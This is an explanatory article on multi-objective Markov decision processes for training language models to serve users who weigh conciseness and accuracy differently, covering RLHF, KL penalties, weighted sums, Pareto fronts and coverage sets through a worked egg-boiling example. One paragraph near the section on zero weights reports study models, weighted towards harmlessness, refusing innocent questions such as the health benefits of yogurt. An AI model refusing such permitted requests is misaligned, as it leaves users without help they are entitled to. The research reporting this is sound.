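# Multi-objective Markov decision processes for aligning language models with several user preferences

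## Background: language models, rewards and conflicting preferences

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice in which each outcome receives several scores instead of one. Researchers in planning developed it for problems such as public transport, where faster journeys and lower pollution can conflict. Since about 2023, others have used it to train language models for users who want different things from an answer. Here, each step is the choice of a token (a word or a piece of one), the scores measure qualities such as conciseness and factual accuracy, and a set of weights represents how much a user cares about each quality.

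Suppose two people ask a language model how long to boil an egg. The first is at the stove and wants a number. The second is writing a cookbook and wants every claim right. Answer A is "Ten minutes." Answer B is a long paragraph that distinguishes soft yolks from hard ones and accounts for egg size and altitude. Answer C is a couple of sentences with some of that detail and a mistake. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

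| Answer | Conciseness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the first user cares only about conciseness and the second only about accuracy, the first should get A and the second B. If the model is instead trained on the average of the two scores, A and B tie at 0.55, and whichever one it learns to give, one user receives an answer worth 0.2 to them. The model would not learn to give C, because its average is lower. If 60 of every 100 users are at the stove and the rest are writing cookbooks, averaging over users gives A 0.62 and B 0.48, so the cookbook writers also get A, "Ten minutes".

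The egg example assumes a question where brevity and accuracy conflict, but for some questions they do not. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Giskard, tested 17 language models and found that instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly affected 11 of them, lowering their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. A short reply leaves little room to explain why a question rests on a false claim. But *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that almost all the models it covers were more accurate when a question asked for one fact than when a longer question asked for the same fact among several, and that accuracy fell the later a fact came in the list.

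### How language models come to have one reward

A language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next token. The standard way of adjusting it to people's wishes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that others then followed. The researchers hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on sample answers. Then they had the contractors rank the model's outputs, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The researchers acknowledge that they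 adjusted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and themselves.

The reward model has to turn comparisons into numbers. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y) and that votes are noisy reflections of it:

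P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded comparisons. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every answer's score changes none of them.

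In the egg example, sixty raters want brevity and always vote for A over B, while forty want accuracy and always vote for B. A wins 60% of the pooled votes, so the fitted score difference is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. A hundred raters who all slightly preferred A, and voted for it six times in ten, would produce the same number, so the score difference doesn't show whether raters disagree strongly or share a weak preference. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) points out that ordinary reward modelling assumes all users have the same preferences. The paper grants that this may be reasonable for factuality and safety, but doubts it for matters such as style. The two users asking about the egg both want a correct answer, but they disagree about how much extra length to accept for accuracy.

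The last stage of RLHF adds a brake. A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, note that a language model loses coherence if training pursues the score without restraint. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and charge a cost for moving away from it. For a policy π and reference model π_ref, the quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts and sampled answers, of

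r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The multiplier β sets the strength of this KL penalty, so a smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point to increase reward.

In theory, this problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives only answers A and B, equally often. With β = 1, the score difference of 0.41 makes the policy give A 60% of the time. This matches the split among raters, but the policy picks at random, so a cookbook writer still gets "Ten minutes" six times out of ten. With β = 0.1, the policy gives A about 98% of the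 time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it. No setting of β gives each person the answer they wanted, because the single reward doesn't depend on who is asking.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) states this as a formal impossibility result for a single reward under diverse preferences, and describes how the majority group's preferences prevail. There is also some limited experimental support. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who favoured concise, detailed or technical answers, and fitted one reward model to their pooled votes. It agreed with the raters 46.9% of the time, which is below chance, and between 40% and 56% depending on the group. Separate reward models for three clusters of raters raised the overall figure to 67.9%. The paper attributes the single model's poor fit to the majority's weight,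 but each group had 20 raters, so the result is better evidence that pooling contradictory votes worsens the fit than that large groups outweigh small ones. The study also used only simple reward models and did not train a language model on them.

### Text generation as a Markov decision process

A language model builds an answer token by token, and the Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of such a sequence of choices. The table lists the parts of an MDP and the form each takes for text in Han and Hu (2026), *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*.

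| Part | In general | For text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Where the process begins | A prompt |
| State | The situation at a given step | The prompt plus the tokens so far |
| Action | What the policy picks | The next token |
| Transition | The probability of each next state | The token joins the end of the text, with certainty |
| Reward | A score for each step | Zero until the stop token, then the score of the whole answer |
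| Discount factor γ | How far later rewards count for less | 1, meaning no discount |

The process ends at the stop token, a special token that marks the end of an answer. For answer A, the actions might be "Ten", "minutes", the full stop and the stop token. The reward is 0 for each of the first three actions and the score for the stop token.

"Markov" means that the distribution over the next state depends only on the current state and action (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). This assumption is doubtful in many applications, because the state may omit relevant earlier events. For text it holds by construction, because each new state is the current state with one token added, so an early word that affects a much later one is still in the state. Keeping every token makes the number of states enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different continuations of ten tokens,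 so no method that visits every state is practical.

All this describes one prompt and one answer. In a longer conversation, the state also includes the user's replies, which the model does not choose, so the transitions are no longer deterministic. The Markov condition still holds if the state includes the whole conversation so far.

For a single answer the process collapses into something simpler. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities:

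π(y | x) = π(y₀ | x) · π(y₁ | x, y₀) · π(y₂ | x, y₀, y₁) · …

Every reward except the last is zero, so the rewards add up to R(x, y), the score of the finished answer. The average total reward for a prompt is then the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all possible answers y. This is the same as the average reward in a bandit problem, where a single draw selects a complete answer from a huge list. Adding the KL penalty preserves this equivalence, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalties on the individual tokens add up to the penalty on the whole answer. The same argument applies to a vector of rewards, with one score per quality, provided that all the scores are given at the end. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a recent paper on training one model for many users, makes that assumption.

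The training method can differ between the two descriptions, even though the objective is the same. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out a mismatch in classical RLHF, which learns its reward from whole answers but then optimises token by token. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the token-level approach is unnecessary for RLHF. In their experiments, RLOO, a simpler method that treats the whole answer as one action, consistently outperformed PPO, the token-level algorithm that was then the usual choice.

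An earlier paper, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), reports a contrary result. On a film-review task, a discount factor of 0.95 gave more natural text than no discount, with about the same sentiment scores. However, discounting breaks the equivalence. Seen from the first token, a reward at the end of a 10-token answer keeps 63% of its value, while one at the end of a 100-token answer keeps 0.6%. With positive rewards, this amounts to a hidden preference for short answers, which is awkward in a model that is supposed to score conciseness separately.

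### Comparing answers on several scores

Any two policies can be ranked by a single reward, but this may not be possible with two or more scores. Without knowing the user, we can only compare policies by Pareto dominance. One policy dominates another if its average score is at least as high on every preference dimension (each quality that gets its own score) and strictly higher on at least one. Among three policies that always answer the egg question with A, B and C respectively, none dominates another, because in any pair each policy scores higher on one dimension. A fourth policy always gives a rambling, half-right answer D, which scores 0.4 on both dimensions. C scores higher on both, so D can be ruled out for every user. A does not dominate D, because A is less accurate.

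The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Among these four, it consists of A, B and C. A policy can be on the front without having a high average score, as C is, with the lowest average of the three.

These ideas reached language models from research on planning. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) brings together a scattered literature and explains why multi-objective Markov decision processes are needed. It describes three scenarios in which combining the objectives first and then using ordinary methods is impossible, impractical or unwise. These scenarios answer the sceptical view that one should always combine the objectives, because any goal amounts to maximising a single running total of reward. The survey traces this view to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis".

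- **The weights are unknown in advance.** A transport planner can turn delay and pollution into money, but the price of pollution credits changes daily, and working out a new plan every day may take too long. It is better to prepare a set of plans that contains a best one for every price.
- **The weights are too hard to state.** A new railway line would spoil a beautiful view, and nobody can say what the view is worth. People find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to put numbers on hypothetical trade-offs, so the planner offers them a range of plans.
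- **The weights are known,** but the rule for combining the objectives is not a simple weighted sum. The combined reward may then no longer add up step by step, and standard methods rely on that.

The first scenario fits a language model closely, since the developer trains it before the user arrives. The second fits many users, who could quickly choose between A and B but would struggle to give accuracy a numerical weight such as 0.7.

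Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) brought the multi-objective view to RLHF in *Personalized Soups*. They argued that the usual single reward behaves like a plain sum of qualities that raters generally like, so it cannot represent qualities that some people want and others do not. Their experiments used three dimensions with two opposed preferences on each: written for a schoolchild or for a specialist, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Combining one preference from each dimension gives eight kinds of user. GPT-4 replaced most of the human raters, and crowdworkers did a smaller check. In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues at Google (2026) formulated the problem as an MOMDP over tokens, with conciseness and factual accuracy as example dimensions. In their version, as in the first of the survey's scenarios, the system does not know a new user's weights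 before interacting with them.

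## From a vector of rewards to one reward

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from the ordinary kind in one part: its reward is a list of K numbers, one per preference dimension, instead of a single number. Roijers and colleagues define it this way for planning problems in general. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, carry the definition over to text, with dimensions such as concise against comprehensive and expert against elementary. The states, actions and transitions stay the same, but choosing token a in state s now earns a vector:

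r(s, a) = (r₁(s, a), r₂(s, a), …, r_K(s, a))

If all the scores are given at the stop token, the reward vector is zero at every earlier step, so r(x, y) can denote the reward vector of the finished answer y to the prompt x.

The egg question needs three new answers at this point, less far apart than the earlier ones. The scores are again invented.

| Answer | Text | Conciseness | Factual accuracy |
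|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Ten minutes, for a hard yolk." | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | "It takes six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a hard one." | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | "It depends on…", then a paragraph about yolks, egg size and altitude | 0.2 | 0.95 |

### The value vector

The value vector of a policy is the average reward vector it earns over many answers. For one prompt it is

V^π = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y)

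and for many prompts it is the average of these vectors. The general definition in Roijers and colleagues adds up discounted rewards over time. For text with no discount and all the scores at the end, it reduces to this sum.

A policy that always gives B has the value vector (0.6, 0.8). It dominates a policy that chooses A or C with equal probability, which has the value vector (0.55, 0.675) and is therefore worse on both dimensions. Choosing A or B with equal probability gives (0.75, 0.6). This policy is more concise but less accurate than always giving B, so neither dominates the other.

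Value vectors have only a partial order, so some pairs cannot be ranked. Roijers and colleagues point out that choosing the best policy then requires extra information about priorities. A function that turns the value vector into one number supplies that information, and the simplest such function is a weighted sum.

### Why a weighted sum gives an ordinary problem again

Let w = (w₁, …, w_K) be a user's weights. The weighted reward of an answer is

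r_w(x, y) = w · r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

The literature calls this step linear scalarization. The weights could enter in two places. A developer could average the scores of many answers first and then weight the averages, or weight the scores of each answer and then average the results. The two calculations agree:

w · V^π = Σ_k w_k · V_k^π

= Σ_k w_k · Σ_y π(y | x) · r_k(x, y)

= Σ_y π(y | x) · Σ_k w_k · r_k(x, y)

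= Σ_y π(y | x) · r_w(x, y)

The second line writes out each entry of the value vector as an average. The third swaps the order of the two sums, which is allowed because the weights do not depend on the answer and the probabilities do not depend on the dimension. The last line is the average of a single reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning maximises.

We can check this with the coin toss between A and C. With equal weights, its value vector (0.55, 0.675) gives 0.6125. Applying the weights before averaging gives 0.65 for A and 0.575 for C, which also average to 0.6125.

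The same swap works when rewards arrive at every token, with or without a discount, because the weighted sum distributes over addition. A developer who knows w can therefore replace the reward vector with r_w and run PPO, RLOO or any other single-reward method unchanged.

It can still be useful to keep the scores separate before combining them. Roijers and colleagues note that the value vector may be easier to estimate than the weighted value in large problems. The training method in *Which Preferences to Train On?* estimates separately for each dimension how much better an answer did than expected, then combines the estimates with the user's weights before updating the model. For a fixed policy, the expected future reward from any token onwards is likewise a weighted sum of the expected rewards in each dimension. Methods based on "successor features" use this to apply new weights without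 retraining.

A weighted sum also gives the same result whether it is applied to the average rewards or applied to each outcome's rewards and then averaged. Under other rules the two results can differ, so it matters which one reflects the user's preferences. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of commuters who keep to a monthly travel budget, and so judge an average over many trips, and commuters who cannot be late on any day, and so judge each trip.

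### What the weights mean

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The set of all such weight vectors is the simplex, which is a line segment for two dimensions, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. With two dimensions, one number determines both weights, so let u be the weight on conciseness and 1 − u the weight on accuracy.

If there is no KL penalty, requiring the weights to sum to 1 does not limit which preferences over policies they can represent. If a user's weights are (1, 3), every policy's weighted value is four times what it would be under (0.25, 0.75), so the ranking of policies is the same. In general, multiplying all K weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking, so K − 1 numbers are enough to specify it.

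The ratio between two weights determines how much of one reward is worth giving up for more of the other. Moving from A to B lowers conciseness by 0.3 and raises accuracy by 0.4, so it is worth making the move if 0.4(1 − u) is more than 0.3u, or u is below 4/7 (about 0.571). Moving from B to C lowers conciseness by another 0.4 and raises accuracy by only 0.15, so u must be below 3/11 (about 0.273). C is therefore the best answer for u up to 0.273, B for u from 0.273 to 0.571, and A for u above 0.571.

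These thresholds are hard to guess from a description of the user. B is the best answer for someone who considers the two qualities equally important, or accuracy twice as important. For someone who considers accuracy three times as important, u is 0.25 and the best answer is C. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real models: if a user considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 may produce a model they did not intend. The thresholds also depend on the units of the scores, since scoring accuracy out of 100 would change what the same weights mean.

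Weights cannot be negative, so a user who wants long answers cannot express this by lowering the weight on conciseness. A weight of zero only stops length from affecting the reward. To reward long answers, the reward vector must include a separate dimension for length, as in the opposed pairs that Chen and colleagues use.

### The KL penalty and the size of the weights

With the KL penalty, the quantity to maximise is

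w · V^π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With the KL penalty, the size of w matters. Doubling every weight changes the objective to 2w · V^π − β · KL, which equals 2(w · V^π − (β/2) · KL). The outer factor of two does not affect which policy is best, so doubling the weights has the same effect as halving β, and the best policy depends only on the ratio w/β. If the weights are kept on the simplex, K − 1 free numbers describe the user's priorities, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference model to satisfy them.

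The penalty is outside the weighted sum and has no weight of its own, both in this formula and in the versions that Chow and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use. A given departure from the reference model therefore incurs the same penalty whether a user puts all the weight on conciseness or on accuracy.

*Beyond Compromise* (2026), which also treats text generation as an MOMDP, instead subtracts the penalty from each dimension's average score. On the simplex the weighted total is the same, because the weights sum to 1 and the K weighted penalties add up to one penalty. But doubling the weights doubles the penalty as well as the scores, so the overall size of the weights again has no effect on which policy is best.

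The choice also affects which policies dominate others. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often. Its value vector is about (0.57, 0.72), so always giving B, at (0.6, 0.8), dominates it. The KL divergence of always giving B from this reference is log 3, or about 1.1. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.11, and subtracting it from both scores leaves (0.49, 0.69). The reference model has no penalty, so it now dominates always giving B. A Pareto front drawn with the penalty inside each score is not comparable with one drawn from the raw scores.

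Spreading the weights over more dimensions also weakens the optimization of each one. A model trained for conciseness alone has a weight of 1 on it, while a model trained with equal weights on two dimensions has 0.5 on each, against the same β. *Which Preferences to Train On?* analyzes this effect for a single model that has to serve every weighting. If the model ignored the weights, its best policy would be the one for the average weights, and β would have to be divided by the number of dimensions to optimize each dimension as strongly as a model trained on it alone. The researchers cut β from 0.2 to 0.1 for two dimensions and to 0.067 for three, and saw better trade-offs. The same runs also allowed the model a larger total distance from the reference, which may explain part of the improvement.

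### Deriving the best policy under the penalty

The derivation of the best penalised policy for a single reward carries over, with r_w as the reward. *EXACT* (2026), another paper on personalising answers, sets it out with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximising under a constraint. For a fixed prompt, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that sum to 1 and maximise

Σ_y π(y) · [r_w(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

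Adding a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r_w(y) − β[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) · exp(r_w(y)/β) times a factor that contains only λ and β. That factor is the same for every answer, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 fixes it. The result is

π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_w(x, y)/β) / Z_w(x)

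where Z_w(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_w(x, y)/β) over all answers. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one such maximum.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reaches the formula by a different route that also shows what the best policy achieves. Substituting the formula into the objective turns it into

−β · KL(π ‖ π_w) + β log Z_w(x)

The second term does not depend on π. The first is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_w, so the highest attainable value of reward minus penalty is β log Z_w(x).

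In the egg example with u = 0.5, the weighted rewards are 0.65 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.575 for C. If the reference model gives all three equally often and β = 0.1, the exponentials are e^6.5, e^7 and e^5.75, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.15. Either halving β to 0.05 or doubling the weights changes the probabilities to about 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06. The next table shows how the probabilities change with the weights.

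| Conciseness weight u | Weighted reward of A, B, C | Best answer | Probability of A, B, C at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45, 0.78, 0.875 | C | 0.01, 0.28, 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.575 | B | 0.32, 0.53, 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.85, 0.62, 0.275 | A | 0.91, 0.09, 0.003 |

The penalty makes the model shift gradually from one answer to another as u changes, rather than switching abruptly at a threshold. At u = 0.5, the user gets something other than their best answer almost half the time, and the average weighted reward falls from 0.70 to 0.665. The penalised policy also isn't on the Pareto front of the raw scores. Its value vector is about (0.64, 0.69), and a policy that gave A 12% of the time and B otherwise would match its conciseness and score 0.75 on accuracy.

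The trained policy also depends on the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the reference model can produce. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever the user's weights, while a rare answer can gain probability, though slowly, as β falls. If the reference model gave B only 1% of the time and split the rest evenly between A and C, then at u = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the trained policy would give B about 2% of the time. B would not reach 75% until β fell to 0.01.

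A language model chooses tokens and not whole answers, so the formula also needs a token-level form. Chow and colleagues give one. Each token has a value Q, its immediate reward plus the value V of the text it leads to, and V is a "soft" average of the values of the tokens that can follow:

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

The best policy then gives each token the probability π_ref(a | s) · exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/β].

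In the egg example, "Ten" leads to A, while "It" leads to B if the next word is "takes" and to C if it is "depends". With u = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the value of "Ten" is 0.65, the weighted reward of A. The value of "It" is 0.656, which lies between the weighted rewards of B and C. The reference model begins with "It" two-thirds of the time, and the slightly higher value of "It" raises that to 68% in the policy. After "It", the policy chooses "takes" 78% of the time, so the probability of B is 0.68 × 0.78 = 0.53, as in the table.

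### A practical exception to the scaling rule

Doubling w is equivalent to halving β in the objective, but not in some training algorithms. GRPO, a popular one, draws a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Traditional RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, but GRPO usually adds it to the training loss separately, as Lambert explains. The division therefore rescales the reward but not the penalty.

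In a group that contains A, B and C once each, at u = 0.5, standardisation turns the rewards of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.575 into roughly 0.16, 1.14 and −1.30. Doubling the weights doubles both the rewards and their standard deviation, so the standardised values do not change. Halving β would still have its effect.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this cancellation for rewards that only record success or failure. A multiplier intended to vary from prompt to prompt cancels out if the developer applies it before the standardisation. The paper's remedies are to apply the multiplier afterwards, drop the division by the standard deviation, or adjust the KL coefficient instead. *Plan-R1* (2025), which treats trajectory planning as language modelling, describes a side effect of dropping the division. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the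 division at least doubles them. If β was chosen with the division in place, the KL penalty becomes too strong without it and suppresses learning.

When GRPO standardises the weighted rewards of the three answers, it divides them by a larger number at u = 0.9 than at u = 0.5, because they are much more spread out. In this group, the same β therefore weighs about four and a half times as heavily against the rewards at u = 0.9 as at u = 0.5. A developer who trains one model for many weightings this way in effect gives each user a different β.

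### What separate weights buy

Suppose a cook at the stove has u = 0.9 and a cookbook writer has u = 0.1. If both receive B, it is worth 0.62 to the cook and 0.78 to the writer, an average of 0.70. If the cook receives A and the writer receives C, the values are 0.85 and 0.875, an average of 0.8625. These averages assume that a point of weighted reward is worth the same to both users.

No other shared answer does better than B. Giving both users A yields an average reward of 0.65, and giving both C yields 0.575. These averages match the rewards in the table for u = 0.5 because, as the linearity derivation shows, averaging an answer's value to two users is the same as valuing it once with their average weights. A model that cannot tell its users apart is therefore a model for a user with the average weights, even if, as in this example, no actual user has them.

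The gain of 0.1625 depends on the users being on different sides of a threshold. Two users with u = 0.3 and u = 0.5 both do best with B, so separate models would give them no gain. The penalty also reduces the gain. With β = 0.1 and the uniform reference, the best shared policy reaches 0.654 after the penalty and the two separate policies average 0.774, a difference of 0.12.

Mistakes about the weights reduce the average value by more than correct weights raise it. If the cook gets C and the writer gets A, the values are 0.275 and 0.45, an average of 0.3625, which is much worse than giving both B. A system that sometimes mixes up these two users beats the shared answer only if it is right more than about two thirds of the time.

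### Coverage sets

A developer who does not yet know the users' weights can prepare a coverage set, which Roijers and colleagues define as a set of policies that contains at least one best policy for every weight vector. When the rule for combining the rewards is a weighted sum, they call it a convex coverage set. Once the developer knows a user's weights, selecting a policy takes one weighted sum and one comparison per policy.

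In the egg example without a penalty, the three policies of always giving A, always giving B and always giving C form a coverage set, and removing any of them would leave some users without their best answer. The coin toss between A and B is also a best policy, but only at u = 4/7, where it ties with A and B, so it can be left out of the set. So can the infinitely many other mixtures like it, all of which are undominated, and any undominated answer that is not best under any weighting, such as the earlier answer with 0.5 on both dimensions.

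The coverage set can grow with the number of prompts. Suppose there are a thousand prompts, each with three possible answers and two thresholds in u where the best answer changes. If all the thresholds are different, the best policy changes 2,000 times as u goes from 0 to 1, so an exact coverage set has 2,001 members. With a KL penalty, no finite set is enough even for the egg question alone, because the best probabilities change whenever u changes.

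### Why the best achievable value is convex

Let V*(w) be the weighted value of the best policy for w. For any fixed policy π, the weighted value w · V^π is a straight line when plotted against u. The line for A rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the line for B falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the line for C falls from 0.95 to 0.2. V* is the highest of the three lines at each point. It starts at 0.95, follows C down to 0.745 at the first threshold, follows B down to 0.686 at the second, and then follows A up to 0.9.

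The result is a convex curve, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The proof takes one step. If a weight vector w is a mixture of w′ and w″, with shares q and 1 − q, then any policy's value at w is the same mixture of its values at w′ and w″. Those values cannot exceed V*(w′) and V*(w″), so

V*(w) ≤ q · V*(w′) + (1 − q) · V*(w″)

With finitely many policies, the curve consists of straight pieces, or flat facets when there are more than two dimensions.

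The gain from separate weights is an instance of this inequality. The left side, at u = 0.5, is the 0.70 that the cook and the writer get from the best shared answer, and the right side is the 0.8625 they get on average when each is served according to their own weights. If the system has the weights right, serving people according to their own weights is never worse on average than serving them all according to the average weights.

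In the egg example, users with mixed priorities are the hardest to satisfy. The curve is lowest at u = 0.571, where the user cares about both qualities and no answer is excellent at both. A convex curve can also be lowest at one end. For example, if A were the only answer, the curve would be a straight line from 0.4 to 0.9, lowest for the user who cares only about accuracy. But *Which Preferences to Train On?* found a similar dip in trained models. Its method searches for the weightings that the current model serves worst. The value was far higher at the two ends of the simplex than near the centre, so the search concentrated on the interior.

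Kim and colleagues prove that V* remains convex with the penalty. For a fixed policy, the penalty is a constant, so it lowers the policy's line without bending it, and V* is still the highest of many lines at each w. There are now infinitely many useful policies, so the corners of V* become smooth. The proof requires a given policy's penalty to be the same for every user. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, the reference model also receives the user's weights in its prompt, so a policy's penalty can change with w and the proof no longer applies as it stands.

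Kim and colleagues' method, PALM, looks for a small set of policies that comes close to the best achievable value for every weighting. They describe this set as a relaxed form of the convex coverage set. Training a policy to find the best value at each weighting would take a lot of compute, so PALM uses convexity to get an upper limit on that value without this training.

The egg example without a penalty shows how such a search can proceed. Training at the two ends of the simplex finds C, with a value of 0.95 at u = 0, and A, with a value of 0.9 at u = 1. The best possible value at u = 0.5 is then at most halfway between these, or 0.925. The better of the two policies achieves only 0.65 there, so a much better policy may exist. Training at u = 0.5 finds B, with a value of 0.70. The straight lines from this point to the values at the two ends set a tighter limit, and the best of A, B and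 C is at most 0.07 below it everywhere on the simplex. If a loss of 0.07 is acceptable, the search can stop.

On a task with four rewards, PALM started from a grid of 14,911 weightings, trained 11 or 12 policies and kept five. It saved much less training on a set of mathematics problems with two rewards, where it trained between 6 and 13 policies for a grid of 13 weightings. The sets of policies it kept generally came closer to the best value the training procedure can reach than equally large sets with evenly spaced or random weights, though PALM trained more policies than it kept and the alternatives did not. That value stands in for the true optimum, which nobody knows for a language model.

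Even spacing works badly because models with very different weights can give nearly the same response. In one of the paper's examples, models were asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. A model with equal weights on its two rewards gave nearly the same response as a model with all its weight on the second, but a model with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave a different one. Similarly, every u between 0.273 and 0.571 leads to the same answer in the egg example.

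### What zero weights permit

If every weight is positive and there is no penalty, the policy with the highest weighted value is always on the Pareto front. A policy that dominated it would score at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so it would have an even higher weighted value, which is a contradiction.

This argument fails when a weight is zero. Suppose a fourth answer reads "Two minutes, for a hard yolk" and scores 0.9 on conciseness and 0 on accuracy. For a user with u = 1, it ties with A at 0.9. A dominates it, but a policy that always gives the false answer is still optimal for these weights. Such a policy is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no policy scores higher on every dimension, but a developer could improve its accuracy without reducing its conciseness. Roijers and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring all the weights to be positive, while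 *Which Preferences to Train On?* and Kim and colleagues include the edges of the simplex.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a model trained with all its weight on harmlessness and zero weight on helpfulness refused to say which animals one can hunt for fun. On a different dataset, models with most of their weight on harmlessness also refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. Besides the weights, the reward model for harmlessness contributed to the refusals on that dataset by giving them high scores. A second reward model, which the researchers had kept out of training, penalised them.

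Without a KL penalty, a small positive weight on accuracy solves the problem. With a weight of 0.01, A scores 0.004 higher than the false answer, so the best policy never gives the false answer. Under a penalty with β = 0.1, however, that lead multiplies the odds of A by only e^0.04, or about 1.04. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A 51 times for every 49 times it gives the false answer.

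## Preferences that a weighted sum cannot express

A weight vector fixes one exchange rate between the dimensions, so it fits a preference only if the user would accept the same trade anywhere on the scale. For a user with u = 0.4, a gain of 0.15 in conciseness always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in accuracy, whether accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.4 to 0.3. Many people would accept that trade in a very accurate answer but refuse it in one that is already mostly wrong.

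### An answer that no weight selects

Suppose the model can also give answer D to the egg question: "It takes six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a hard one. Add a minute for large eggs." Answer D scores 0.4 on conciseness and 0.85 on accuracy.

No other answer dominates D, because A and B are less accurate and C is less concise. But no weights make D the best answer, because its weighted reward is higher than B's only if u is below 0.2 and higher than C's only if u is above 1/3. At u = 3/11, for example, B and C tie at 0.745, while D scores 0.727.

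A point on the Pareto front is supported if it is best for at least one weight vector. Among the policies that always give the same answer, those that give A, B and C are supported, but the one that gives D is not. If we plot the two scores against each other, D lies just below the line from B to C.

A user may still like D best. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may choose the mixed site to please clients with different interests, even though it would not be the most valuable site at any prices for the two minerals.

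A small difference in scoring can change whether an answer is supported. If D scored 0.5 on conciseness instead of 0.4, it would be the best answer for u between 0.25 and 0.33.

### The case for tossing a coin

One reply is that D is unnecessary if policies can choose at random. A policy that gives B or C with equal probability has the value vector (0.4, 0.875), which matches D on conciseness and beats it on accuracy, so D is no longer on the Pareto front.

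In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved that the value vectors of randomised policies form a convex set, so any point on the line between two achievable vectors is also achievable. Every policy on the Pareto front is therefore best for some non-negative weights. Researchers had long thought that the set was not convex and that weighted sums would miss parts of the front. For single answers, the result is immediate because mixing two policies mixes their average scores in the same proportions.

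Finding these randomised policies with weights is harder. The coin toss between B and C is optimal only when u is exactly 3/11. If u is slightly lower, the best policy is always to give C, and if it is slightly higher, always to give B. Even at 3/11, every mixture of B and C ties, so training could end at any of them. Lu and colleagues remove the ties by adding the entropy of the policy's choices to the reward, as a bonus for randomness. Each weight vector then has one best value vector, which changes smoothly with the weights. On four simulated robot tasks, their method did better than earlier weighted-sum methods and varied less between runs, although too large a bonus lowered final performance.

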